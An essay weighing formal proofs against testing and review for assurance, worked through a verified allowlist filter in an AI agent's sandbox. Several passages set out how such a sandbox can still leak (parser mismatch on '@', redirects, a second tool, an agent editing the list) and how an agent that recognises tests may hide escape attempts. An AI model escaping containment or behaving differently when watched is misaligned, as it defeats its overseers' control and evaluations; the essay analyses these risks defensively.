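# Do formal proofs of a system's internal properties give more assurance than informal methods or no method?

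## Proofs of internal properties and the three comparisons

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a mathematical model of a program, has a stated property. A few industries have long used it. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, list 32 verified systems in use, among them compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, an airport shuttle and software for a nuclear power station. Most software never gets a proof. Reid, Church and colleagues (2020), in *Towards making formal methods normal*, informally estimate that well under 1% of developers used formal verification. Other developers rely on informal methods: testing (running the program on chosen inputs), fuzzing (running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs), code review, and red-teaming, in which people attack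 a system on purpose. Plenty of code gets no deliberate check.

The choice between formal proofs, informal methods and no method now also concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command or fetching a file. Agents often work inside software meant to contain them, and people who rely on that software want assurance, meaning justified confidence that a claim about the system is true. A proof can provide some assurance, but the statement it establishes is usually different from the one people care about.

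### What a formal proof consists of

Every formal proof starts from a specification, a formal statement of the property to be proved. *Securing the agentic era* (Google, 2026) introduces a verifier for the Common Expression Language, in which engineers write access rules. In one example, an engineer believes that every request arrives on either a low port or a high one (a port is a number that identifies a service on a machine) and writes the condition "port above 1024, or port at most 80". Tests with ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all pass. The verifier sends the condition to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. Provers of this kind check whether the negation has a solution, which here would be a port above 80 and at most 1024. The tool returns 81 as a counterexample. If the negation had no solution, the condition would hold for every integer, including those no one tested.

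Specifications can include conditions. In the same tool, an author can write "assume" and "assert" lines, and the verifier checks that the assertions hold whenever the assumptions do. One of Google's examples assumes that a request has no approval and that its sender is not an administrator, and asserts that the rule refuses it. The verifier finds a privileged request to a production system that the rule still allows, because an earlier line admits such requests without checking for approval. A proof of this form covers only requests that meet its assumptions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* similarly describes its proofs as covering all inputs that satisfy the stated preconditions.

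The difference between testing and formal verification is easiest to see when the same code is used for both. Reid and colleagues give a short check in the programming language Rust that multiplies two whole numbers between 1 and 1000 and confirms that the result lies between 1 and 1,000,000. A fuzzing library draws random numbers from the two ranges, runs the multiplication some number of times and reports any failure. The verification library that Reid and colleagues built covers every pair in the same ranges, and its tools search for any pair that breaks the condition. A tester could try all million pairs, but a string of a hundred bytes has about 10^240 possible values, so a tester can only sample them.

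A single failing test shows that a program is incorrect, but no number of passing tests shows that it is correct, as Huang and colleagues point out. A completed proof shows that the program is correct for every input the specification covers, but a failed proof attempt may mean only that the tool could not decide. No tool can avoid this outcome entirely, because none can decide correctness for every program in a useful programming language. Google's verifier labels suspected problems "Inconclusive" when they depend on functions it has no model of.

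A model checker takes a description of a system's states and the steps between them, follows the possible sequences of steps, and reports the path to any state that breaks the specification. It suits protocols and designs with a manageable number of states. The consultancy Thoughtworks contrasts this systematic exploration with theorem proving, which derives the property by rules of logic. Theorem proving can cover infinitely many cases, as a proof by induction covers all whole numbers.

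The word "proof" is ambiguous. A proof in a mathematics or cryptography paper is an argument that persuades expert readers. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes a 1979 remark by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis that for almost all theorems, nobody has ever carried out the formal deduction. A machine-checked proof is that deduction, written in a language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. It then matters very little who wrote the steps, so language models can write useful proofs even though they make mistakes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that Lean detects most of their hallucinations and errors, though the models still try to "cheat".

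A checked proof rests on things that nobody has proved, and these make up its trusted base. The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls memory and keeps other programs apart). Its developers proved that the C code, and on some processors the binary, behaves as the specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of boot code;
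- hardware that works to its specification, and no misbehaving device with direct access to memory;
- for the proof that secrets do not leak, a hardware model that captures all the relevant channels, which the developers know to be false, since it leaves out timing;
- the consistency of higher-order logic, and a proof checker that checked this particular proof correctly.

The developers consider the last item the least worrying, and they advise anyone worried about the proof to worry first about the code and hardware assumptions. They also review the unproved low-level code thoroughly by hand, so even this much-cited proof is used alongside an informal method.

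The verification boundary separates the code that a proof covers from the code that people trust without one, and a headline can easily hide where it runs. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs about the encryption code of the messaging service Signal, which AI agents had written in Lean. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report over three million lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, and adds that they concern a harness program for one-to-one sessions and messaging, not Signal's whole library. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specification and the description of the machine, which readers have to take on trust, at some 26,000 lines; the low-level cryptography is assumed to be correct. Human experts reviewed every specification, as ETV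 Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports, and the team also tested the formal method informally by putting two old, already repaired bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times the system proved the buggy version insecure.

Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, complains that "verified" is an overloaded word and places claims of verification on two scales. One is the strength of the property, from "no division by zero" up to full correctness and control over information flow. The other is the distance to reality, since a proof may concern an abstract model, the source code or the binary that runs. A system can be called "verified" because of a weak property proved of its binary or a strong property proved of a model, and these support quite different conclusions.

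### A correct filter in a leaking sandbox

Suppose an AI agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the programs inside it can do. The agent may send requests only to a short list of hosts (named machines on the network). The sandbox enforces this with a filter, a function that takes a request as a string of text and returns "allow" or "deny".

The internal property is that, for every request string, the function returns "allow" only if the host is on the list. This is a statement about one function, so a proof can settle it without any assumption about the agent. The theorem holds whether the string comes from a well-behaved model, a confused one, or one that an attacker has taken over. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting the stored memory of AI agents, has machine-checked theorems of this kind, which hold for arbitrary agent strategies and independently chosen attacks.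 Such theorems are useful to anyone who cannot predict what a language model will do.

The owner of the sandbox cares about the claim that no request reaches an unlisted host in a million uses. This claim concerns a running system, with a network and other software around the function, and does not follow from the property.

Even if the proof is flawless, the program that opens the connection may parse the string differently from the filter. If a request contains an @ sign, for instance, the filter might take the name before the sign as the host, while the network library connects to the name after it. In that case the specification defined "the host" wrongly, and a proof checker could not have detected the error. A listed host may also answer with a redirect, which the library follows without calling the filter again. Somebody may install a second tool in the sandbox that opens connections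 without using the filter. An agent with permission to write files may edit the list, and the filter would then correctly enforce the altered list. A listed host may also be a relay that forwards traffic anywhere.

None of this contradicts the theorem. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, from the group behind the seL4 verification, warns that formal proofs establish exactly what their authors stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Work on AI agents has the same gap between the function that makes a decision and what surrounds it. The Lean proofs in *PerMIT* cover two of the design's optional features "at the gate level only". The wider integration of those features, the version that several users share, and the paper's probability bounds have no machine-checked proof. Oracle's *From AI assistance to governed AI action* similarly cautions that checking an agent's planned actions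 against formal policies does not show that the model, or the system as a whole, is correct.

Even a filter that denies everything satisfies the property, because "only if" rules out wrong permissions without requiring the filter to permit anything. A buyer who is told only that the filter is verified could end up with an agent that can't fetch anything.

The claim can also be true when the system lacks the internal property. A filter that mishandles one strange string lacks the property, but the claim is still true if nobody sends that string in a million uses and nothing else goes wrong. The property is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the claim. It is evidence for the claim, and its strength as evidence depends on how probable the various failures are.

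### The question as MIRI put it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Critics often accused its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, where "friendly" roughly means having goals that are good for people. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 MIRI post by Luke Muehlhauser, explains what the phrase can and cannot mean.

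Muehlhauser describes three ways in which "provable security", a selling point in cryptography for decades, disappoints. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that anyone able to decrypt messages in his system could also factor a certain large number. Factoring is hard as far as anyone knows, but nobody has proved it, so the system's security was conditional on that assumption. Ron Rivest then pointed out that the formal requirements ignored an easier attack, in which the attacker tricks the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. Attackers have also read secrets from a computer's power consumption, which such proofs usually ignore. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" signature scheme in 2007, and Hwang and colleagues showed in 2009 that it was easy to break because its four-page proof contained an error that nobody had detected.

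Machine checking is a good way to catch the error in the four-page proof, but it doesn't help with Rabin's unproved assumption or the attack that Rivest described, because both lie outside the deduction being checked.

Muehlhauser concludes that proofs cannot give a 100% guarantee of security, safety or friendliness, but are meant to provide more confidence than one would otherwise have, "all else equal". In a footnote, he tentatively distinguishes proofs about an AI's internal structure from proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. He had not found Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly", but thought that if Yudkowsky had used it, he likely meant proofs about internal structure, which would raise confidence in the AI's friendliness. This is a guess about Yudkowsky's usage, not a worked-out theory, but the same distinction separates the filter's property from the claim about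 the sandbox. In another footnote, MIRI says it does not expect to verify an entire AI system. Possibly only an agent's top control layer could be verified.

In October 2014 Muehlhauser extended the first footnote after a reader sent him passages from Yudkowsky's older writings. In one, a mailing list message from September 2005, Yudkowsky compared an AI rewriting its own code to processor design, where engineers choose the intermediate steps of a proof and a machine verifies it. He granted that proof is not certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent. But he considered it critical that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure."

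Suppose, for illustration, that people check an argument by eye and that each step has one chance in ten thousand of containing an error they miss, independently of the others. An argument of ten steps is then sound with probability 99.9%. For ten thousand steps, the probability is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. With a proof checker, the remaining risk is an error in the logic or the checker, which all the steps share, so the risk hardly grows with length. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that modified itself many times and would accumulate errors without a proof checker.

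His remark applies only to the length of the proof, not to the 26,000 trusted lines in the Signal work. People wrote or approved each of those lines, any of them may misdescribe the processor or the security goal, and no checker compares them with the world. The specification therefore reintroduces independent sources of failure, and a longer specification has more of them.

### Three comparisons

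MIRI's post also contains a much bolder claim, roughly that a system proved correct "might work" and one without a proof "definitely won't work". Whether this is true of AI depends on how much of an AI system a specification can capture. The claim compares a system that has a proof with one that doesn't, and leaves open whether the second was checked in other ways. Elsewhere, Muehlhauser compares proofs with other methods and credits them with more precision than any other available. The phrase "all else equal", like his description of proofs as a useful complement to testing, instead concerns adding a proof to existing checks.

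The three comparisons are proof versus no check, proof versus informal methods, and informal methods plus proof versus informal methods alone. They can give different results for the same filter. Some of the doubt about the claim concerns the function, which may return "allow" for a string it should refuse. The rest concerns the function's surroundings, such as the redirect, the second tool and the edited list. A proof of the internal property removes nearly all the doubt about the function but does not reduce the doubt about its surroundings.

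**Proof against no check.** Without any deliberate check, the owner still has some confidence in the claim, based on what they know about the programmer, the simplicity of the function and how similar filters have fared. This is the no-method baseline. A proof almost has to improve on it, but so would an afternoon of testing, so beating the baseline is poor evidence for proof in particular. Part of the gain may even come from writing the specification rather than from the proof itself. Writing one forces somebody to decide what "the host" means, and practitioners of formal methods often say that this work improves the design. Reid and colleagues mention this argument and add that people who write their tests before their code say the same about tests.

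**Proof instead of informal methods.** A proof can give more or less assurance than informal methods. The seL4 project claims that formal verification is generally stronger than traditional ways of gaining assurance, and for the function itself this is hard to dispute, since no amount of sampling covers every string. But a tester who sends requests through the finished sandbox and records where the connections actually go is checking the network library, the redirects and the current list together. Reid and colleagues point out that verification can easily start from wrong assumptions about the environment, whereas testing usually exposes them. If most of the doubt is about the environment, an owner who drops the tests to pay for a proof should end up less confident of the claim than before.

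**Proof added to informal methods.** Adding a proof while keeping every test and review can hardly weaken the evidence, provided that nobody reads more into the theorem than it states and nobody distorts the system to make it provable. The gain depends on how much doubt the other methods leave. If two reviewers have read a twenty-line function and a fuzzer has run on it for a week, a proof may remove little further doubt. A proof adds more when the function is intricate and faces an adversary, because random inputs seldom hit the one bad string, while an attacker, or a capable agent trying to escape its restrictions, will search for it deliberately. Google recommends combining proof with informal methods for access rules that AI agents write, because an agent may write a rule that fits the existing tests but fails in production.

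"All else equal" also leaves out the cost of a proof. The fair comparison is between adding a proof to existing tests and spending the same money on more testing and review, which can give more assurance than the proof.

In Huang and colleagues' table, verification effort ranges from a quarter of a person-year for CoCon, a conference-management system of about 15,000 lines, to 250 person-years for about 150,000 lines at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 2020 Reid and colleagues thought that a lot of formal verification would fail even a yearly cost-benefit test. Six years later, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* puts the cost of AI-written proofs at a few dollars per line of Rust, with high variance by algorithm and model. If that rate held for a 200-line filter, the proof would cost several hundred dollars, perhaps the same as a day of an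 experienced reviewer's time.

The estimate might not apply to the filter, because it comes from cryptography, where published standards already describe in detail what the code should compute. For most applications, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, someone must first specify how the program should behave. For the filter, that means defining what counts as a host, a request and a list. Since the proof itself takes so little effort, much of the total effort may go into this human work. The owner could instead spend the same day watching where the sandbox's connections go, which would be a better use of her time if redirects worried her more than strange strings.

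## What no check, review and testing can each support

How much a proof of the filter is worth depends on how confident the sandbox's owner could already be without one.

### No deliberate check

An owner who checks nothing can still judge a system by the record of other software, but that record is not very encouraging. In *Is Parallel Programming Hard*, McKenney (2017) half-jokingly writes that only trivial programs are free of bugs and that a reliable program has no *known* bugs. By these definitions, any reliable program that isn't trivial contains at least one bug that nobody has found.

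Such bugs differ widely in how often they cause failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, reprints measurements from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan removed a program's bugs one at a time. With one bug removed, the program failed on 98% of inputs. With two removed it failed on 11%, with three on 0.26%, and with six on about 0.08%. The no-method baseline includes less care than six repairs, and even after six, a program failing at that rate would fail about 770 times in a million uses.

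Other faults rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. The number of bugs in a program is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails.

Some complex software has an excellent record. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But a record like this doesn't simply transfer to a new program. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds the next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a programmer whose five earlier filters all worked, the probability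 that the next one works is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this figure assumes that the new filter resembles the old ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

The filter's own past use is better evidence, provided that somebody would have noticed a failure. A crash is obvious, but a request can reach an unlisted host without anyone noticing, so a year without complaints may only mean that nobody looked at the connections.

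### What review finds

In a traditional code inspection, as McKenney describes it, the developer reads the code aloud and explains why it works, one or two others raise problems, and a moderator takes notes. Linux developers do much the same by email. When McKenney posted one of his first Linux kernel patches, reviewers reported bugs before he had decided how to test it. He fixed them and reposted the patch, they found more, and after many rounds he wasn't sure he had ever tested it. He attributes this partly to luck, since somebody with long experience with such code happened to want the feature and reviewed the patch immediately.

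Estimates of the share of defects that inspections find range from 50% to 90%. Experimenters have tried to raise this share by using two teams instead of one, or by requiring repairs between the first team's reading and the second's, but neither change made a significant difference. Much more of the variation came from differences in the reviewers, the code's author and the code itself, so one company's inspection figure poorly predicts another's.

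A detection rate can be turned into confidence with a little arithmetic. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the filter contains a fault, and asks for a review that would find such a fault with probability d. If the review finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

0.2 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.2 × d).

A clean review lowers the owner's estimate of the chance that the function is faulty from 20% to about 11% if d is 50%, and to about 2.4% if d is 90%. The 20% is an assumption, and the average detection rate may not apply to the particular fault she is worried about, because reviewers find obvious mistakes more often than subtle ones.

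The same problem limits the value of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each independently find half of all faults, together they find 75%. But if half the faults are easy and both reviewers find exactly those, the second adds nothing. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect among teams that write the same program separately in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Experiments showed some gain in reliability, though much less than independence would imply, partly because an input that one version gets wrong is likely to be hard for the others too. Language models can now review code as well, and an owner can ask for twenty reviews as easily as one, but twenty reviews by the same model are probably far from independent.

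### The arithmetic of clean tests

The failure rate p is the probability that the next request is one the filter mishandles. The filter always gives the same answer to the same string, so the uncertainty is about which string comes next. Butler and Finelli explain that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that the randomness comes from its surroundings, which supply the inputs.

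If requests arrive independently and each test fails with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. McKenney's example is a bug that makes one test run in ten fail. If the bug were still there after a repair, five runs would all pass with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so five clean runs are weak evidence that the repair worked. It takes 44 clean runs to bring the chance of passing by luck below 1%. For a bug that shows in one run out of a hundred, it takes about 458.

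The same formula gives an upper bound on p. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which n tests would all come back clean 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the filter's failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A filter at the bound would let through about 300 bad requests in a million uses.

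People easily misread such a bound. If the repair did nothing, the chance of 44 clean runs would be 1%. McKenney writes that 44 clean runs give a 99% probability that the repair was a real improvement, but that probability also depends on how plausible the repair was to begin with. If only one repair in a hundred works, 44 clean runs raise the probability that this one worked to about 50%.

To get the probability that the owner actually wants, that of a clean million uses, one has to say what she believed before the tests. The usual way of representing ignorance is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over that prior, the chance of n clean tests is the integral of (1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n clean tests followed by m clean uses is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance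 of m further clean uses after n clean tests:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m = 1, this is the formula Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods. The results for the filter and a million uses are as follows.

| Clean tests | 95% bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | about 50% |
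| 19,000,000 | 1.6 in 10 million | about 95% |

Ten thousand tests without a failure give the owner almost no support for her claim. As a rule of thumb, a series of tests without a failure supports even odds that the system will get through the same number of uses without one. For 95% confidence, she needs nineteen times as many failure-free tests as planned uses.

Before any tests, the uniform prior makes the filter as likely to fail on more than half of all requests as on fewer, which is very pessimistic for a twenty-line function. Littlewood and Strigini allow for better-informed observers. In the simplest version of their model, which measures testing in hours, an observer's earlier knowledge counts as b additional clean hours. Similarly, an owner whose knowledge of the programmer counted as a million clean tests would start at even odds without running one. The difficulty is justifying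 b, because a strong enough prior makes the tests irrelevant. The uniform prior also assigns zero probability to the filter never being wrong. A proof has most of its effect on this probability, called the probability of perfection.

### Testing against a specification

These calculations treat the program as a black box that receives random requests. A tester with a written specification can do better, because software can then generate inputs and check every output against the specification without a person working out the right answers.

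Chin and Pearce (2021) measured how close testing comes to formal verification. They used Whiley, a programming language in which specifications are part of the code and a verifier tries to prove that each function meets its specification. From the compiler's test suite they took 126 faulty programs that only the verifier could reject, and ran an automatic tester on them instead. The tester tried very small inputs, such as whole numbers from −2 to 2 and lists of at most two items. It caught between 81% and 84% of the programs at every setting except the smallest, which allowed only zeros and empty lists and caught 69%.

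Chin and Pearce then examined 21 misses by hand. In 17 of them no test could have found anything. Some had no bug at all and lacked only an annotation that the verifier needs. In others, one function relied on something that another function's specification didn't promise, though its code happened to deliver it. Leaving those 17 out, the tester caught about 96% of the faulty programs. (The second kind still matters to a maintainer, who may later rewrite the function within its specification and break the code that calls it.)

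These programs were small, and most were written to contain one particular error. On a larger set of 1,826 programs with small random changes, the tester found no fault in 326. Chin and Pearce inspected 33 of these and judged that 9 contained a bug that testing could have detected. The tester also did badly wherever small inputs weren't enough. For example, valid input to one tic-tac-toe program had to include a list of nine squares.

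So the filter's owner can get part of the assurance of a proof with less work. Once someone has written a formal definition of "the host is on the list", a machine can check the filter against it on every short string in minutes. A proof would add assurance about long or peculiar strings that no small example resembles.

### Claims that testing cannot reach

A million uses is a modest target. The figure most often quoted for critical systems in passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. That is a reasonable demand, since a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

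Butler and Finelli calculated what it would take to show by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in about 10^10 hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once they would wait 114 years, and budgets for such systems seldom allow more than ten copies. One failure would also be too few for a reliable estimate.

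Even if developers repair bugs as they test and extrapolate the improvement, reaching the target would take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from Nagel and Skrivan's data. On the line they fitted to the program described above, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters, and the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. Finding the last of those bugs would take around 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. An extrapolation this long from a handful of points can't be accurate, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for the method to be practical.

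Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because developers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, testers had seen 40 failures when the estimated mean time to the next was 289 units. By the 130th failure, total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so a cautious assessor counts only the tests without failures since the last change to the code.

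They also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap, such as a company's good record or the use of several independently written versions. Each helps somewhat, and combining them properly helps a little more, but they judged that the total still fell far short of what aircraft required. They thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they believed no such problems yet existed.

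According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical class of software, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The argument is weaker for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli were considering flight controls that take in ten or more inputs a second and can't be tested faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They set such cases aside as irrelevant to real-time systems, but a filter is much closer to them. If one call takes a microsecond, 19 million tests take 19 seconds. Even a provider who wanted 95% confidence in a trillion failure-free uses would need only about 220 days on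 one processor, or a few hours on a thousand.

So the amount of testing needed doesn't rule out a very strong claim about a function this small. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades and made a similar concession. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment, and the oracle that decides if an answer is right, could be trusted. They also objected to readers who had attributed a fixed numerical limit to them, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

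The main weakness in testing the filter is the oracle. Nobody can judge 19 million answers by eye, so the tester needs a second program that extracts the host from each request. If whoever writes it also believes that the host comes before the @ sign, both programs will make the same mistake on every such request and the tests will all pass. A proof against a specification with the same error would also succeed. The tester can avoid this problem by watching where the connections actually go, but at ten real connections a second, 19 million tests take about three weeks.

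### When the sums fail

All these formulas assume that the tests resemble the uses. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and observe that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. If a filter has passed a million tests made from ordinary web addresses and the owner then replaces the language model that drives the agent, the new model may send unfamiliar kinds of requests. If 1% of its requests are unfamiliar, a million uses will include 10,000 of them, and for those the tests give the owner no more assurance than the no-method baseline.

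A failure rate measured on random inputs is almost meaningless when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose the filter wrongly allows any request that begins with four particular bytes. A random string begins that way about once in 4.3 billion times, so a million random tests would all pass with a probability of 99.98%. Somebody who reads the code and sees the mistake can send those bytes every time, and the filter will fail every time despite having passed the million tests. Testers can choose inputs as an attacker would, which finds more bugs, but the results are then no longer a random sample, so the 3/n bound no longer applies.

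Testing is also harder with language models, because a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. This affects tests in which the owner puts an agent in the sandbox and watches whether it tries to get out, but not tests of the filter alone, which returns the same answer to a string whoever sends it.

Suppose the agent never attempts an escape when it recognises a test. Then only the tests that it mistakes for real use are informative. If it recognises 99% of them, 10,000 clean sessions provide only as much evidence as about 100, and the upper bound on its rate of escape attempts rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. If it recognises them all, the sessions provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use, however many the owner runs. She usually doesn't know what share of tests the agent recognises, so she can't adjust the bound to account for it. Making tests more realistic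 helps, as does recording what agents do in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

### A stronger informal baseline

Language models now also search for bugs by writing and running inputs meant to break a program. This changes the comparison with proof, since many of the arguments for proof date from a time when the alternative was a few reviewers and random test inputs. A model can find the four special bytes by reading the filter's code, while random testing would almost never hit them. Its false alarms are also easy to dismiss if it has to supply a request that gets through the filter.

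A clean result is harder to interpret. Its weight depends on how often the model finds a fault that is there, which the owner can estimate by planting faults in copies of the code. The formula for clean tests then applies to the model. If it finds all of 20 planted faults, the 95% bound on the share it misses is about 14%, so 20 successes don't yet justify calling it 95% reliable. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because whoever planted them already knew what to look for.

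The owner in the earlier example saw a 20% chance of a fault in the function. If a human review that catches 70% of faults finds none, that chance falls to 7%. If a model's search that catches 90% of the faults such a review misses also finds none, it falls to about 0.7%. A proof could then remove less than one percentage point of doubt about the function, compared with twenty if neither check had been done. All of these rates are illustrative, and the 90% would be hard to establish for the subtle faults that a good reviewer misses.

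But attackers can use the same models. A clean search shows at most that one model, with limited computing time, found no way through the filter. An attacker may have more time or a newer model, so an owner who relies on searches has to repeat them as models improve. Better models don't weaken a correct proof about unchanged code, so a proof is worth more to an owner who expects capable attackers for years than to one who will replace the filter next month.

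## How far a proof should raise confidence

A proof that the filter meets its specification supports the claim that the filter never fails. It doesn't give the owner a failure rate to compare with her test results.

### The probability of perfection

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, connects the two kinds of claim with an idea he credits to Bev Littlewood. An assessor who would never accept that a program is perfect may accept that it is possibly perfect, and can say how probable that is. A perfect program will never fail, however long people use it. Perfection is a stronger condition than correctness because the program's written requirements must be right as well as met. A filter that follows the mistaken definition of "host" in requests with an @ sign is correct but imperfect.

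A perfect program doesn't fail, so all the risk comes from the case in which the program is imperfect:

P(failure) = P(failure if imperfect) × P(imperfect).

If the assessor pessimistically assumes that an imperfect program always fails, the chance of failure is at most the probability of imperfection. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance of n independent uses without a failure as

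p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n,

where p is the probability of perfection and q is the failure rate of the program if it is imperfect. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. With p = 0.9, the chance of a clean record is at least 90%, whether the owner plans a million uses or a trillion. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, compare this with what testing would have to show. For 90% confidence that a system will get through 10,000 uses without an accident, an assessor needs evidence of a failure rate no higher than about 1 in 100,000. A 90% probability of perfection gives at least the same confidence, and continues to give it if the system stays in use for ten times as long.

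Rushby and colleagues argue that this explains how aircraft software certification works. The standard they cite has 71 objectives for the most critical software, and meeting them largely means examining requirements, specifications and code. Nobody expects to find faults at that stage, and finding one would cast doubt on the whole development. On their account, the extra objectives for more critical software raise p. This was a hypothesis in 2014, and they proposed asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that met certain objectives would ever fail because of flawed requirements.

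It is hard to estimate p well. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon see the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software assess few products and rarely learn their true failure rates. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, estimate p from the record of similar earlier systems made by the same process. This is better than a guess, but a system that has run for years without failing may still have a fault that no input has triggered.

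### Rushby's hazards

A machine-checked proof should raise p, though not all the way to 1, and Rushby lists the reasons.

The requirements may be wrong before anyone formalises them. Rushby thinks this is the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but he leaves it out of his account of formal verification. His account concerns small backup programs whose requirements come directly from the safety case (the structured argument that the whole system is safe), so an error in those requirements would invalidate far more than the program.

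The formal specification may fail to express the requirements. It may contradict itself, in which case anything can be proved from it and the proof is worthless. Verifiers can rule this out, for instance by exhibiting a model that satisfies all the axioms. More often, a specification is consistent but wrong. When researchers first ran mechanical checks on a number of specifications written in the Z notation, some of them industrially important, they found flaws in most. Rushby recommends "challenging" a specification by trying to prove statements that ought to follow from it, or by running it as a program where the logic allows. The filter's owner could try to prove that the host in a request with an @ sign is the name after the sign, and she would find the mistake when the proof failed.

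The proof may also leave gaps. Two tools may interpret the same notation differently, or the proof may cover an algorithm but not its hand translation into C. A specification can use exact square roots while the machine computes rounded ones. To address these gaps, Rushby proposes generating tests from the most detailed specification and running them on the real platform.

The prover itself may accept a false theorem, which is what non-specialists tend to worry about most. Many provers reduce this risk by checking every step with a small kernel. The kernel of the prover HOL Light is about 400 lines of code, and a strengthened version of HOL Light has been used to prove that kernel sound. By 2009, all the major verification systems had contained flaws, but Rushby knew of no false result that had reached wider use.

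Rushby declines to give the hazards exact weights, but from personal experience he ranks errors in the specification first, gaps in the proof second, and an unsound prover a distant third. For a backup program that needs a probability of imperfection of about 1 in 10,000, he would allot most of that to specification errors and proof gaps, and about 1 in 100,000 to the prover.

The ranking is more convincing than the figures. Rushby believes that careful challenges can reduce the chance of a wrong specification to about 1 in 10,000, but he reports no data on how often challenged specifications later proved wrong. His figures also exclude mistaken requirements, which are a large part of the sandbox owner's worry. Nobody has derived her requirements from a safety case, and she may not have thought of cases like the redirect and the second tool.

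### The filter, worked through

The inputs in this example are illustrative. The owner starts with a probability of 0.5 that the sandbox will never let a request reach an unlisted host. She then receives a machine-checked proof about the filter, and thinks that

- the specification covers the claim with probability 0.8, which allows for mistakes like the one about the @ sign;
- the assumptions hold with probability 0.9, which allows for redirects, a second tool and an edited list;
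- the proof is sound with probability 0.99.

If the three are independent, they all hold with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.713, and the sandbox is then perfect. If any of them fails, the owner treats the proof as uninformative and returns to 0.5. Her new probability of perfection is

0.713 × 1 + 0.287 × 0.5 = 0.856.

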